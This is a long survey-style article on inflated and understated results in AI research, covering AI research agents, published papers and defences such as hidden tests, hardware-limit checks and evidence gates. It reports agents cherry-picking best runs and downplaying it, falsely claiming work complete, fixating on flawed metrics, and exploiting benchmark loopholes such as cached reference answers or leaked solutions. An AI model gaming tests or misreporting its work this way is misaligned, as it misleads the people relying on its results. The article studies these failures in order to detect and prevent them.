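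Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the agents overstated their results by training many nearly identical models and submitting the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, though their transcripts show that they knew they were doing it. Once the evaluators removed the effect of this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

Picking the best result for each dataset inflates scores more than picking the one model with the highest average. In the earlier example of 20 equally good systems, reporting the best score gained about 3.7 points from luck. An agent that does this separately for each of five datasets gains that much on every one, and those scores may not all come from the same model. If it reported the model with the highest average, it would gain only about 1.7 points.

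Agents can also pursue a bad metric that people have given them. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-week effort to improve two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system using agents. One agent had to sort millions of books into groups, subgroups and smaller subgroups. The main metric was the similarity of the books within each group, averaged over the three levels with more weight on the larger groups.

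The agent found that it could raise this score by creating more groups, since smaller groups contain more similar books. At the deepest levels, many groups contained only one book, which made them useless for browsing. The researchers limited the number of levels and added a usability metric. In 15 runs with more than 150 experiments in total, the agent never met all three of the resulting targets at once. The researchers concluded that the targets conflicted. The agent had never questioned them, which the researchers call metric fixation.

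Chandran and colleagues observed metric fixation in only one of the two systems. The other had a single metric, which measured how often six recommended books included the customer's next purchase. They conclude that metric fixation couldn't occur there. But a single metric can also be the wrong one, and without a second metric to conflict with it, the problem may go unnoticed.

That agent did produce a useful result. A system that had taken engineers four weeks to build scored 3.8% on the metric, and the agent raised this to about 6.9%, or 1.82 times as high. The agent could see the scoring program but couldn't change it, so this gain is better evidence than a score from a test the agent had designed.

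### Newer agents and results that outsiders can check

*Into the Unknown* found that newer models were much more reliable than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5 met 59.5% of the integrity criteria and Opus 5.5 met 90.4%. Opus 5 falsely described work as complete in 11 papers, compared with two for Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims in four papers and GPT-6 Astra in one. Progress wasn't steady, since Opus 5 did slightly worse on integrity than Opus 4.8. The benchmark predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

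A paper passes the check only if it meets every criterion, as with exact match, so the number of passing papers makes this progress look more sudden than it was. With about 18 independent criteria per paper, an agent that met 66.5% of them would pass 0.06% of the time, while one that met 97.8% would pass 67% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's actual pass rate was 73%. A pass count of zero therefore doesn't mean an agent's reporting was entirely unreliable.

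Agents have also produced results that people can verify without relying on the agents' own account. A mathematician can check a proof, and a software developer can test whether a reported security flaw exists. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a clear change in the public record of discoveries in both fields.

METR found no such change in a third area, algorithm optimisation. It tracked records on seven problems, including training a small language model quickly and playing chess. Language models had contributed real improvements to the records on two of them, but records weren't falling noticeably faster than before. An accurate report of one new record can still mislead readers into thinking the whole field has sped up.

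Peer reviewers have accepted a few papers by AI agents, but acceptance is weaker confirmation than rerunning the experiments, which reviewers rarely do. Kirgis and colleagues report that Sakana submitted three AI-written papers to a conference workshop in 2025 and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Another company's agent had a paper accepted at a major language conference, although people helped prepare the manuscript. Reviewers also often disagree. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the accepted ones.

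### The missing comparison with people

None of these benchmarks shows that agents overstate their results more often than human researchers do. Lee and colleagues didn't have people attempt the same 15 directions under the same conditions. Fei and colleagues contrast their agents with a human researcher who checks each result and fixes a broken baseline before publishing, but they didn't measure how often people do that.

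Human papers contain many errors too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automated check of about 250,000 p-values in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. That figure can't be compared directly with the 84% of agents' papers that failed the integrity check, because the psychology check looked for inconsistent numbers within each paper, while the AI judge compared each paper with the agent's code and logs. Human researchers seldom publish complete records of their work, so a similar audit of their papers would usually be impossible.

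The shadow evaluations come closer to comparing agents with people, because people had already written papers on the same questions. But those people had spent months on their research, and no blind review compared their papers with the agents'. To find out whether agents are less reliable than people, researchers would have to give people and agents the same questions, collect complete records from both, and have the same judges assess the papers blind.

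## How often published AI papers overstate or understate ability

Researchers also audit papers written by people. Some count the papers that contain a particular error, while others remeasure a claimed gain to see how much of it remains. A few look for papers that understate AI's ability.

### Data leakage across the sciences

In 2022, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 329 papers with data leakage, using reviews that other researchers had published. They revised the total to 294 in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023). The list on their website, last updated in May 2024, has grown to 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields.

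Counts like these can be wrong too. The 2022 list included all 62 papers from a review of radiology research, but the current list includes only 16. The count for a review of computer security fell from all 30 papers to 22.

Of the 41 reviews, 20 give both the number of papers they examined and the number with errors. Together they found leakage in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. The other 21 give only the number with errors, so the total of 648 can't be converted to a rate. The share ranges from 15% in a review of neuroimaging to 100% in two other reviews. One review of legal research supplies 156 of the 560 papers, and without it the overall share is 48%. The 55% could be too high for science in general if reviewers chose fields where they suspected a problem, or too low because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code.

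Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined 12 papers on civil-war prediction that had shared their complete code and data. Because a paper with leakage can still reach a true conclusion, they also measured how much the errors mattered. Only four papers had errors, and they were the same four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression.

One of the four papers filled in missing values for the training and test data together, so information from the test cases could shape the training data. Another gave its model variables that stood in for the outcome it was supposed to predict. Logistic regression also benefited from the leaks, but the complex models picked up the false patterns more easily.

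Correcting the errors removed the complex models' advantage in three of the papers. In the fourth, it cut the complex model's lead over logistic regression from 0.14 to 0.01, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case without one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

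Results without leakage could also be less certain than they looked. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without a significance test or measure of uncertainty. One tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of war and reported an AUC of 0.85. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that AUC and found that the model was not significantly better than its baselines.

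### Reasoning gains measured again

In 2025, critics re-examined a series of papers that used reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. This training rewards a model for solving problems, mostly in mathematics, whose answers a program can check. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested many of the trained models and the models they were trained from, using the same software and suitable settings for each.

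Many of the original papers relied on very small tests. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues changed only the random seed, the standard deviation of a model's score was 5 to 15 points. Running one model on different computers moved its AIME score by up to 8%. A team could also gain several points just by reporting its best run.

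The OpenRS developers further trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from its larger R1 model, and reported gains of 10–15% on three sets of competition problems. In the retest, the starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, and the three OpenRS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The gain held up for DeepScaleR, which began from the same DeepSeek model. It scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 and kept a similar lead over the starting model on the 2025 competition, with 30.3% against 22.3%. Three teams trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. The improvement barely carried over to the newer and harder problems of AIME 2025, where the starting model scored 8.7% and the trained versions scored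 between 7.8% and 10.7%.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points from rewarding correct answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined this and six other popular papers on reinforcement learning, and found that most had reported scores for their starting models well below those in official releases or standardised tests.

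*Spurious Rewards* gave the starting model a score of about 49%, which puts the model trained on random rewards at about 70.4%. The gain depends on which starting score the reader subtracts:

- With the paper's baseline, 70.4 − 49.0 = 21.4 points.
- With the baseline from Hochlehnert and colleagues, 70.4 − 64.3 = 6.1 points.

On this calculation, about 15 of the 21.4 points come from a low baseline. The baseline also affects how effective random rewards seem relative to correct ones. With the paper's own baseline, random rewards produce 74% of the gain from correct rewards. With the higher baseline, they produce 45%, a gain of 6.1 points compared with 13.5 for correct rewards. The two trained models differ by 7.4 points with either baseline.

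The second subtraction is also flawed, because its two scores come from different test set-ups. If the better set-up would have raised the trained model's score too, the real gain is more than 6.1 points. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not retest the trained models, so their analysis gives good reason to distrust the figure of 21.4 but can't establish the correct one.

### Scoring both models the same way

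In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) scored a starting model and its trained successor with the same program. Researchers usually use a program to extract a model's answer from its text, and some of these programs read only an answer inside a box, a formatting command common in mathematics. On one science question, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the correct answer was B, while the version trained with reinforcement learning put B in a box. Both answers were right, but a program that reads only boxes would mark the unboxed one wrong.

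On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points with the box-only program. When Lyu rescored the same answers with a program that also read answers in ordinary text, the gain was 9.8 points. Across 46 comparisons, covering four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three general tests, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain came from the format of the answers. Lyu also had language models read a sample of the responses, without labels showing which model had written each one, and this check put the share at 77%.

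These percentages don't apply to every reasoning model, since Lyu found almost no such effect in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by another method. Lyu also chose the prompts and applied some of the extraction programs to tests that the programs' developers hadn't used them for, so the model's developers did not publish the 30.6-point gain. On mathematics problems, both models in a pair already put nearly all their answers in boxes, so a change of format probably doesn't explain the gains that Hochlehnert and colleagues confirmed on MATH-500.

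| Training | Starting model and test | Gain first measured | Gain after re-measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRS | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 10–15% (across three tests) | 0.2 to 2.6 points |
| Random rewards | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 21.4 points | About 6 points (only the baseline changed) |
| Correct rewards | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 28.8 points | About 13.5 points (only the baseline changed) |
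| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 30.6 points | 9.8 points |

### Why random rewards could help at all

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the rise from random rewards in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the same training did little for a Llama model or made it worse. Much of Qwen's apparent gain came from adapting to the template around each question. Without the template, the model already scored about as well before this training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also warns that prompt format can substantially change the baseline scores of Qwen's mathematics models.

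Memorised test questions may account for some of the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the remainder for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training leads the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

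The training algorithm can also strengthen habits the model already has. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO, a popular algorithm for this kind of training, on a choice between two actions that were equally good on average. GRPO still favoured whichever action the model had been more likely to choose at the start. If a model's usual approach to mathematics works well, using it more often could raise the score even though the rewards contain no information about which answers are right.

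The prompt can also supply useful information. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave a model random rewards and replaced the questions with random tokens. Results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with instructions to solve a mathematics problem. *Checking the Checkers* calls the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings. The studies agree, however, that a test older than the model can make almost any reward look useful.

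### Mistakes in published AI papers

Rerunning experiments is expensive, so Bianchi and colleagues used language models to look for mistakes in the text of 2,500 AI papers. One copy of GPT-5 searched each paper for errors with a clear right answer, such as a false step in a proof or a number that contradicted a table. A second copy tried to remove false alarms. The system flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, just over half of them in mathematics or formulas.

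The researchers checked flags from 60 papers by hand and found that 83.2% were real mistakes. To estimate how many mistakes the system missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the system found 60% of them. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, about 3.9 of the 4.66 flags per paper would be real, and the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes. But the 60 papers weren't a random sample, since each had at least one flag that the system rated as potentially serious, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

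The system was less reliable at judging which mistakes matter. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, it called 76 substantive and the human checkers called 86 substantive, but only 62 mistakes were in both groups. One of those 62 was a paper's claim that a dataset had 30 million pairs, when it had about 0.3 million.

The average number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices can't explain the whole increase, because the number also rose when the researchers checked only the first ten pages. They did not establish the cause.

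The system would have missed most of the errors discussed earlier in this section, because Bianchi and colleagues told it to ignore choices about experimental design and it couldn't run code. It could therefore raise no flags on a paper with a badly measured baseline and several on a paper with a sound result but typing errors in its formulas.

### Testing old models and writing about "AI"

A paper that under-measures its baseline understates the starting model's ability and so overstates how much training helped. Many papers only understate ability, because they test a weak or badly configured model and draw conclusions about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers published since 2022 that tested language models in areas such as medicine, law, coding and education.

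The researchers measured each model's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. For 12,668 papers, they could compare the best model each paper tested with the best one publicly available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

The gap depends heavily on when researchers ran their tests, and most papers don't give a test date. For those papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, which gave a median gap of 10.45 points. Assuming no delay raises the median to 14.84, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. The median was 3.52 in the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score. Researchers who reported dates may also have chosen models more carefully than others, so their median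 could be too low for the rest. In all of these estimates, the typical paper tested a model behind the best available, but 10.45 could be far too high.

The gap grew by about 4 points a year. In 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older. Most of these papers said only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed meant GPT-3.5, so the count depends on that assumption. Only 174 of the papers named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3.

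Test results depend on settings as well as the choice of model. Of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode and had a readable full text, only 21.2% reported whether the mode was on. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrated how much settings could matter by starting with a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and estimating that nine downgrades would reduce it to 9.9%. This is weak evidence about settings, because the effects of only three downgrades were measured directly, and all three also involved switching to an older model.

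About 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general, not just the model tested. This tends to be more misleading when the result is negative. If an old model can do a task, newer ones probably can too, but a finding that "AI cannot diagnose this disease" may be out of date before it is published.

Gringras and Salahshoor found no significant difference in the size of the gaps between papers with negative conclusions and papers with positive ones. The negative papers might be expected to have larger gaps if old models were producing many false claims of inability. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies on better models, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change.

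### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models and ordinary models on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The paper reported that reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but that accuracy fell to zero for both on the hardest.

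Lawsen replied with a short comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and argued that the tests caused the models' failures. The models had to list every move in Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks, or 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. At ten tokens per move, a model limited to 64,000 tokens can write out the solution for 12 disks but not for 13.

The comment also pointed out that some puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, this is impossible for six or more pairs, but the Apple team had counted failures on these puzzles against the models. Lawsen also asked models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes far less text than listing every move, and reported that they did well.

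As with exact match, the all-or-nothing scoring could make a steady error rate look like a collapse. A model with an independent 1% chance of error on each move would complete the 31 moves for five disks 73% of the time, but the 255 moves for eight disks only 8% of the time.

The Apple team still had good evidence of a real weakness. Models began to fail at Tower of Hanoi well before 13 disks. As puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning despite having plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could almost always solve Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Neither the token limit nor the impossible puzzles can explain that failure. The team suggested that the model had seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

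The follow-up *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) supported parts of both arguments. Models still struggled with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of about eight disks, even when they could give the solution in stages, but they solved very large River Crossing puzzles once the researchers used only solvable ones. The fairest conclusion is the narrower one that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out some long procedures by hand. The results didn't establish a general limit on reasoning, and AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics.

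### Why the percentages can't be combined

Leakage was found in 55% of reviewed papers, potentially substantive mistakes in at least 23.8% of AI papers, and overly general conclusions in 52.5% of abstracts. These rates can't be added together, because one paper can have several of these problems and each percentage comes from a different set of papers.

The figures also measure different things. Lyu's 82% is a share of the points gained, not the share of claims that were false. The median of 10.45 in *Frontier Lag* is a distance between models. An outdated model can make AI look worse than it is, but this doesn't offset overstatements elsewhere, because a false claim about one system doesn't correct a false claim about another.

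Most papers in these audits did not claim a breakthrough, so the overall error rate may not hold for those that did. Errors affected a third of the civil-war papers with complete code and data, but all of the papers that claimed a large advantage for complex models. A similar pattern elsewhere would not be surprising, because an error that inflates a score also makes the result more likely to look like a breakthrough.

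To estimate the share of false breakthroughs, researchers would have to define a breakthrough claim in advance, take a random sample of such claims and re-measure each one, including those nobody had questioned. The civil-war study comes closest, but it found only four claims, all in one field. All four were wrong, but there would be about a 5% chance of that result even if only 47% of such claims were wrong.

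## Which review practices catch errors earlier

Kapoor and Narayanan found the errors in the civil-war papers after publication, when checking the papers meant rerunning other people's analyses. A team that spots a faulty metric before its experiment may only have to rewrite a few lines of code. Early checks usually take less work, but each misses some kinds of error, so later ones are still worth doing. Researchers have tested few of these practices in controlled trials. For most, the best evidence is that they would have caught known errors.

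### Before the experiment

Before running an experiment, a team can write down its metric and the results that would count as failure. For a walking robot, the team might count a trial as failed if the torso touches the ground. Writing this down takes an hour or two and stops the team from choosing a flattering metric afterwards.

The plan should also specify what the score is meant to measure. In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2026) point out that most benchmarks report average accuracy, which treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, also takes into account which questions a system got right, so two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates. A team that chooses between these methods after seeing the results can pick the one that favours its model. Jo and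 Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers record and justify such choices, but their proposal is not evidence that the card reduces errors.

Planning ahead doesn't fix a bad metric. Even if Krcah had committed in advance to rewarding the height of a creature's centre of gravity, the motionless towers would still have scored well. Someone also has to compare the finished work with the plan. That comparison would have shown that Claude Fable 5 never started four planned experiments.

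A team can test a metric by trying it on trivial systems that should score nothing. On KernelBench, the team could have submitted three such programs. One that requests memory for its answer and writes nothing could have passed by receiving memory that still held PyTorch's answer. One that always writes the same number would have solved tasks whose answer never changes, and one that returns its input would have passed as ReLU. Running all three on 250 tasks takes only 750 short runs. But trivial systems won't reveal exploits that take skill, such as finding hidden source code, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

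Benchmark designers can also close known loopholes before anyone runs the test. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a test that keeps the reference answer in memory until the comparison is over, so a new kernel can't be assigned the memory that holds it. A program also inspects each kernel's code and rejects any that rely entirely on an existing library. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Ascend processors, includes rules against cheating in its specification instead of leaving the problem to later reviewers.

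### Speeds the hardware can't reach

Before announcing a speed record, a team can calculate the shortest time the hardware allows. A program that has to read 4 GB from memory at 2 TB per second needs at least 2 ms. If the measured time is 1 ms, either the program didn't read all the data or the timing is wrong.

Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the minimum time an Nvidia H100 needs to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the low-precision BF16 format. Multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes about 2N³ operations, which is 137 billion here. The H100 can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 ms. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 MB, which takes at least 0.029 ms at 3.35 TB per second. The chip can do both at once, so the minimum time is the larger figure, 0.138 ms.

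Checking whether a claimed kernel speed is possible takes minutes, and outsiders can do it without seeing the code. But the check catches only impossible speeds. If a valid kernel takes 0.30 ms, an invalid one that takes 0.15 ms will still pass as long as the hardware could run that fast.

A runtime far below what legitimate programs achieve is also a reason to look closer. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* is a first-hand account of a competition to find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of matrices quickly. One entry scored 1.203 ms by using cached results, so the solver never ran during timing. The fastest version without this trick took 29.932 ms, about 25 times as long.

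The check can also raise false alarms. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix takes far fewer operations than ordinary matrix multiplication, so a correct shortcut would look impossible against a limit based on the ordinary method. The limit must be based on the correct method that needs the fewest operations. Small inputs can also stay in the chip's fast cache between runs, which makes a program look faster than it would be on new data. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which scores kernels against hardware limits, clears the cache before every timed run. It also checks whether a program has tampered with the timing or hidden work from the timer.

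### Recordings, second metrics and baselines

Watching a few randomly chosen recordings of a system's apparent successes is a good way to find common failures. If 20% of those successes are degenerate, a sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are degenerate, the chance is about 10%, and reaching 95% takes 299 recordings. Rare exploits often produce the highest scores, so a team should also watch its highest-scoring runs.

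Transcripts can also reveal faults in the test. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution accidentally left in a configuration file. Reviewers should open the files too, since the AutoResearchEval judge that could open them found more of the problems than the judge that saw only transcripts.

A second metric helps most when it is hidden from the system being tested. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* gave agents a public set of tests to improve on and kept a more realistic set hidden. In 73.8% of attempts on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, which tests algorithm design, the public score rose without any gain on the hidden tests. The study calls all of these reward hacking, but some may be ordinary overfitting, in which a program fits the public tests too closely without exploiting a loophole. Either way, the public score would have supported a false claim of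 progress. This check requires someone to write the hidden tests and keep them secret.

Tuning a baseline fairly can take much more computing time. Suppose a team tries 50 settings for its own method and five for the baseline, the settings make no real difference, and scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the team reports the best score for each, its method will lead by about 2.2 points on average, purely by chance. Trying 50 settings for the baseline too would take 45 more runs.

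Even prizewinning papers can make claims that are later disputed. Schaeffer and colleagues recount the dispute over a paper that won an award at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022 for work claiming that condensing a dataset before training could protect the privacy of the people in it. Carlini and colleagues replied that the technique was no more private than a naive baseline and did worse than a standard method. They also found that one assumption in the paper's proof was stronger than the result being proved.

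### Trying to break your own result

Work on image classifiers shows why researchers should try to disprove their own results. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it slightly. Attackers usually find these changes by using the network's gradient, which indicates how to alter each pixel to increase the error. Many teams proposed defences and reported that they stopped these attacks.

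In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading AI conference. They found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. Rounding pixel values, for example, can make the gradient zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value. The classifier may still be easy to fool, but the attacker can't use the gradient to work out how to change the image. Athalye and colleagues replaced such steps with smooth approximations when they calculated the gradient. With this and other new attacks, they broke six of the defences completely and one partly.

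Rerunning the original tests would have confirmed the original results, because the old attacks did fail. The defences had to be tested with attacks designed for them, and researchers in this field came to expect authors to try such attacks themselves. But in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences whose authors had done so. Authors may not try as hard as a critic would, or may not think of the right attack.

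AI agents can act as critics. For *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which tests small coding agents, a lead AI session fixed the protocols in advance. Some agents built the test kit, and others re-implemented or reran the work to look for faults. The paper says that "verified" refers to this process, not to human review. Separate agents can still share a mistaken assumption, especially if they run on the same model.

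Asking an agent to criticise its own work is less reliable. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, self-criticism reduced reward hacking on KernelBench by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench, and in some settings it made the problem worse.

### Checklists, code and logs

Conference reviewers have only a few weeks to check papers for errors. Schaeffer and colleagues report that NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. They say that finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes much longer than a review period.

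In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy that encouraged authors to submit code. About three-quarters of accepted papers came with code that year, up from less than half the year before. The programme had no control group, and code sharing was already becoming more common, so the policy may not have caused the whole increase. These figures also don't measure how many errors reviewers found in the code.

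Code alone may not show where a reported number came from. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 AI research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. Saving logs takes little work if a team plans for it, but recreating them later may mean repeating the experiment.

Contest organisers can save money by rerunning only the top entries. The plan for *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), a contest for agents that play Minecraft, was to inspect the training code behind those entries, rerun it and check that the new agents behaved like the submitted ones. This would catch a team that submitted clean code to hide rule-breaking, but not an agent that exploited a bad metric within the rules.

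### AI help for reviewers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled trial of a review practice, which tested whether AI feedback improves reviews. The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 read each selected review along with the paper and sent the reviewer optional, private suggestions about vague comments, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks.

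| Outcome | Selected for feedback | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in the review's length | 21 words | 7 words |
| Average length of the authors' reply | 855 words | 807 words |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

Among reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The feedback had no statistically significant effect on acceptance rates or on the average change in reviewers' scores.

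According to the study's summary, reviews grew by 80 words on average, but that figure covers only reviewers who chose to update their reviews, and they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Being selected increased review length by 14 words. Similarly, researchers who compared versions without knowing which was which preferred the revised review in 89% of cases, but the revised reviews came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions.

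The feedback cost about 50 cents per review, or roughly $9,500 for the 18,946 reviews that received it. That is cheap for clearer reviews, but the trial didn't measure whether reviewers caught more errors in the papers. The system also rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because it had to support each one with a quotation from the paper.

The trials with planted errors are better evidence on that question. AI checkers found 60% of the errors in one trial and up to 71% in another. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) warns that AI reviewers can also inflate ratings. It cites a study in which GPT-4's comments overlapped with human reviewers' comments (39.2% for ICLR papers) about as much as two humans' comments overlapped with each other. An AI reviewer that raises the same points as people may also miss the same errors.

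Conferences are already using these tools. AISTATS 2027 will give authors an AI review alongside the human ones, according to its *Call for Papers*. For 2026, the theory conference STOC offered authors an optional AI check of their mathematics before submission. It didn't share the results with reviewers, so authors could fix errors privately.

### Gates and evidence trails

An AI research system can also withhold a result until a program finds the evidence for it. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system with two gates. Before a task runs, the approval gate checks that the plan names the files and measurements that would prove success. After it runs, the verification gate checks that the run finished, the files exist, and any required measurements fall within the planned range.

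Chen tried three set-ups on the same eight tasks, once each. Without gates, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks without evidence for any of them. Chen reports a "hallucination rate" of 100% for this set-up, 25% with only the verification gate, and 0% with both gates.

The 25% figure is misleading because it counts two tasks on which the verification gate found that evidence was missing and correctly blocked a false claim. The approval gate caught bad plans before they wasted computing time. The tasks took 24 minutes with no gates, 28 with verification alone and 26 with both gates, so using both added about 8% to the time.

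The 0% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the study counted a claim as false if it failed essentially the same test that the verification gate applies, so a claim that passes the gate will nearly always pass the test. An agent could still pass both by attaching a real file from the wrong experiment or using a bad metric. The approval gate also blocked one task because its plan contained placeholder text, even though the setup without that gate completed the task and produced the evidence.

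Evidence tracing goes further by linking each claim to its source. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, describe a Google system that tags factual statements with their evidence, such as a line in an experiment's log, as it drafts a paper. Programs and language models then compare the statements with the evidence, and the system rewrites or removes any that don't match. The team audited 15 papers from this system and 15 from each of four others:

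| System | Reported score reproduced | References that didn't exist | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

The audit found errors that someone reading only the papers would have missed. In one case, AI Scientist-v2 reported a score of 25.39, which came from a side experiment, but the code it submitted scored 22.79.

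The comparison favours ScientistOne because the same team built the system and the audit around the same standard. Some of the other systems' failures also had innocent causes, such as missing files. Meng and colleagues advise against comparing AI Scientist-v2 on the last column, because its design didn't suit the benchmark.

Evidence tracing missed some errors too. One ScientistOne paper described a search guided by a language model, although its code never called one. The check on numbers allowed a difference of 5%, and vague exaggerations such as "near-optimal" could get through. The team also wrote in its own article that every system matched or beat human experts on all five tasks, but the results table shows that three systems had higher costs than the experts on a task where lower is better. *EviGraph* (2026), a later system, checks and repairs its evidence throughout the research.

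### KernelGuard and the fall in cheating

*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes KernelGuard, a defence against cheating in live programming competitions. KernelGuard combines fixed rules, hardware limits and a language model that looks for new exploits. When the model flags one with high confidence, the exploit becomes a rule that a simple program can check with little computation.

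The team tried KernelGuard in three competitions to write fast kernels for AMD processors. Before the team introduced it, 3.45% of submissions were hacked (4,889 of 141,800). Afterwards, 0.37% were (152 of 40,998). The whole period lasted 32 days.

The fall is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove that KernelGuard caused it. The contestants or the stage of the competition may have changed at the same time. One automated agent can submit thousands of programs. If a single agent had made 4,000 of the hacked submissions and then left, the rate of hacking among the remaining submissions would have been about 0.65% without any new defence.

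Some cheats may also have learned to avoid detection, but that alone is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If the true rate had stayed at 3.45%, there would have been about 1,414 hacked submissions in the second period, and the team would have had to miss 89% of them.

The best way to measure KernelGuard's effect would be to randomly assign contestants to compete with or without it. An easier option would be to run the same past submissions through each version of the defence. This would show how many more exploits the new version catches, but not whether it discourages people from cheating.

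### Public submissions and author videos

According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, authors may submit at most five papers each, under their own names. The organisers post every submission publicly, so outsiders can look for errors before the committee decides.

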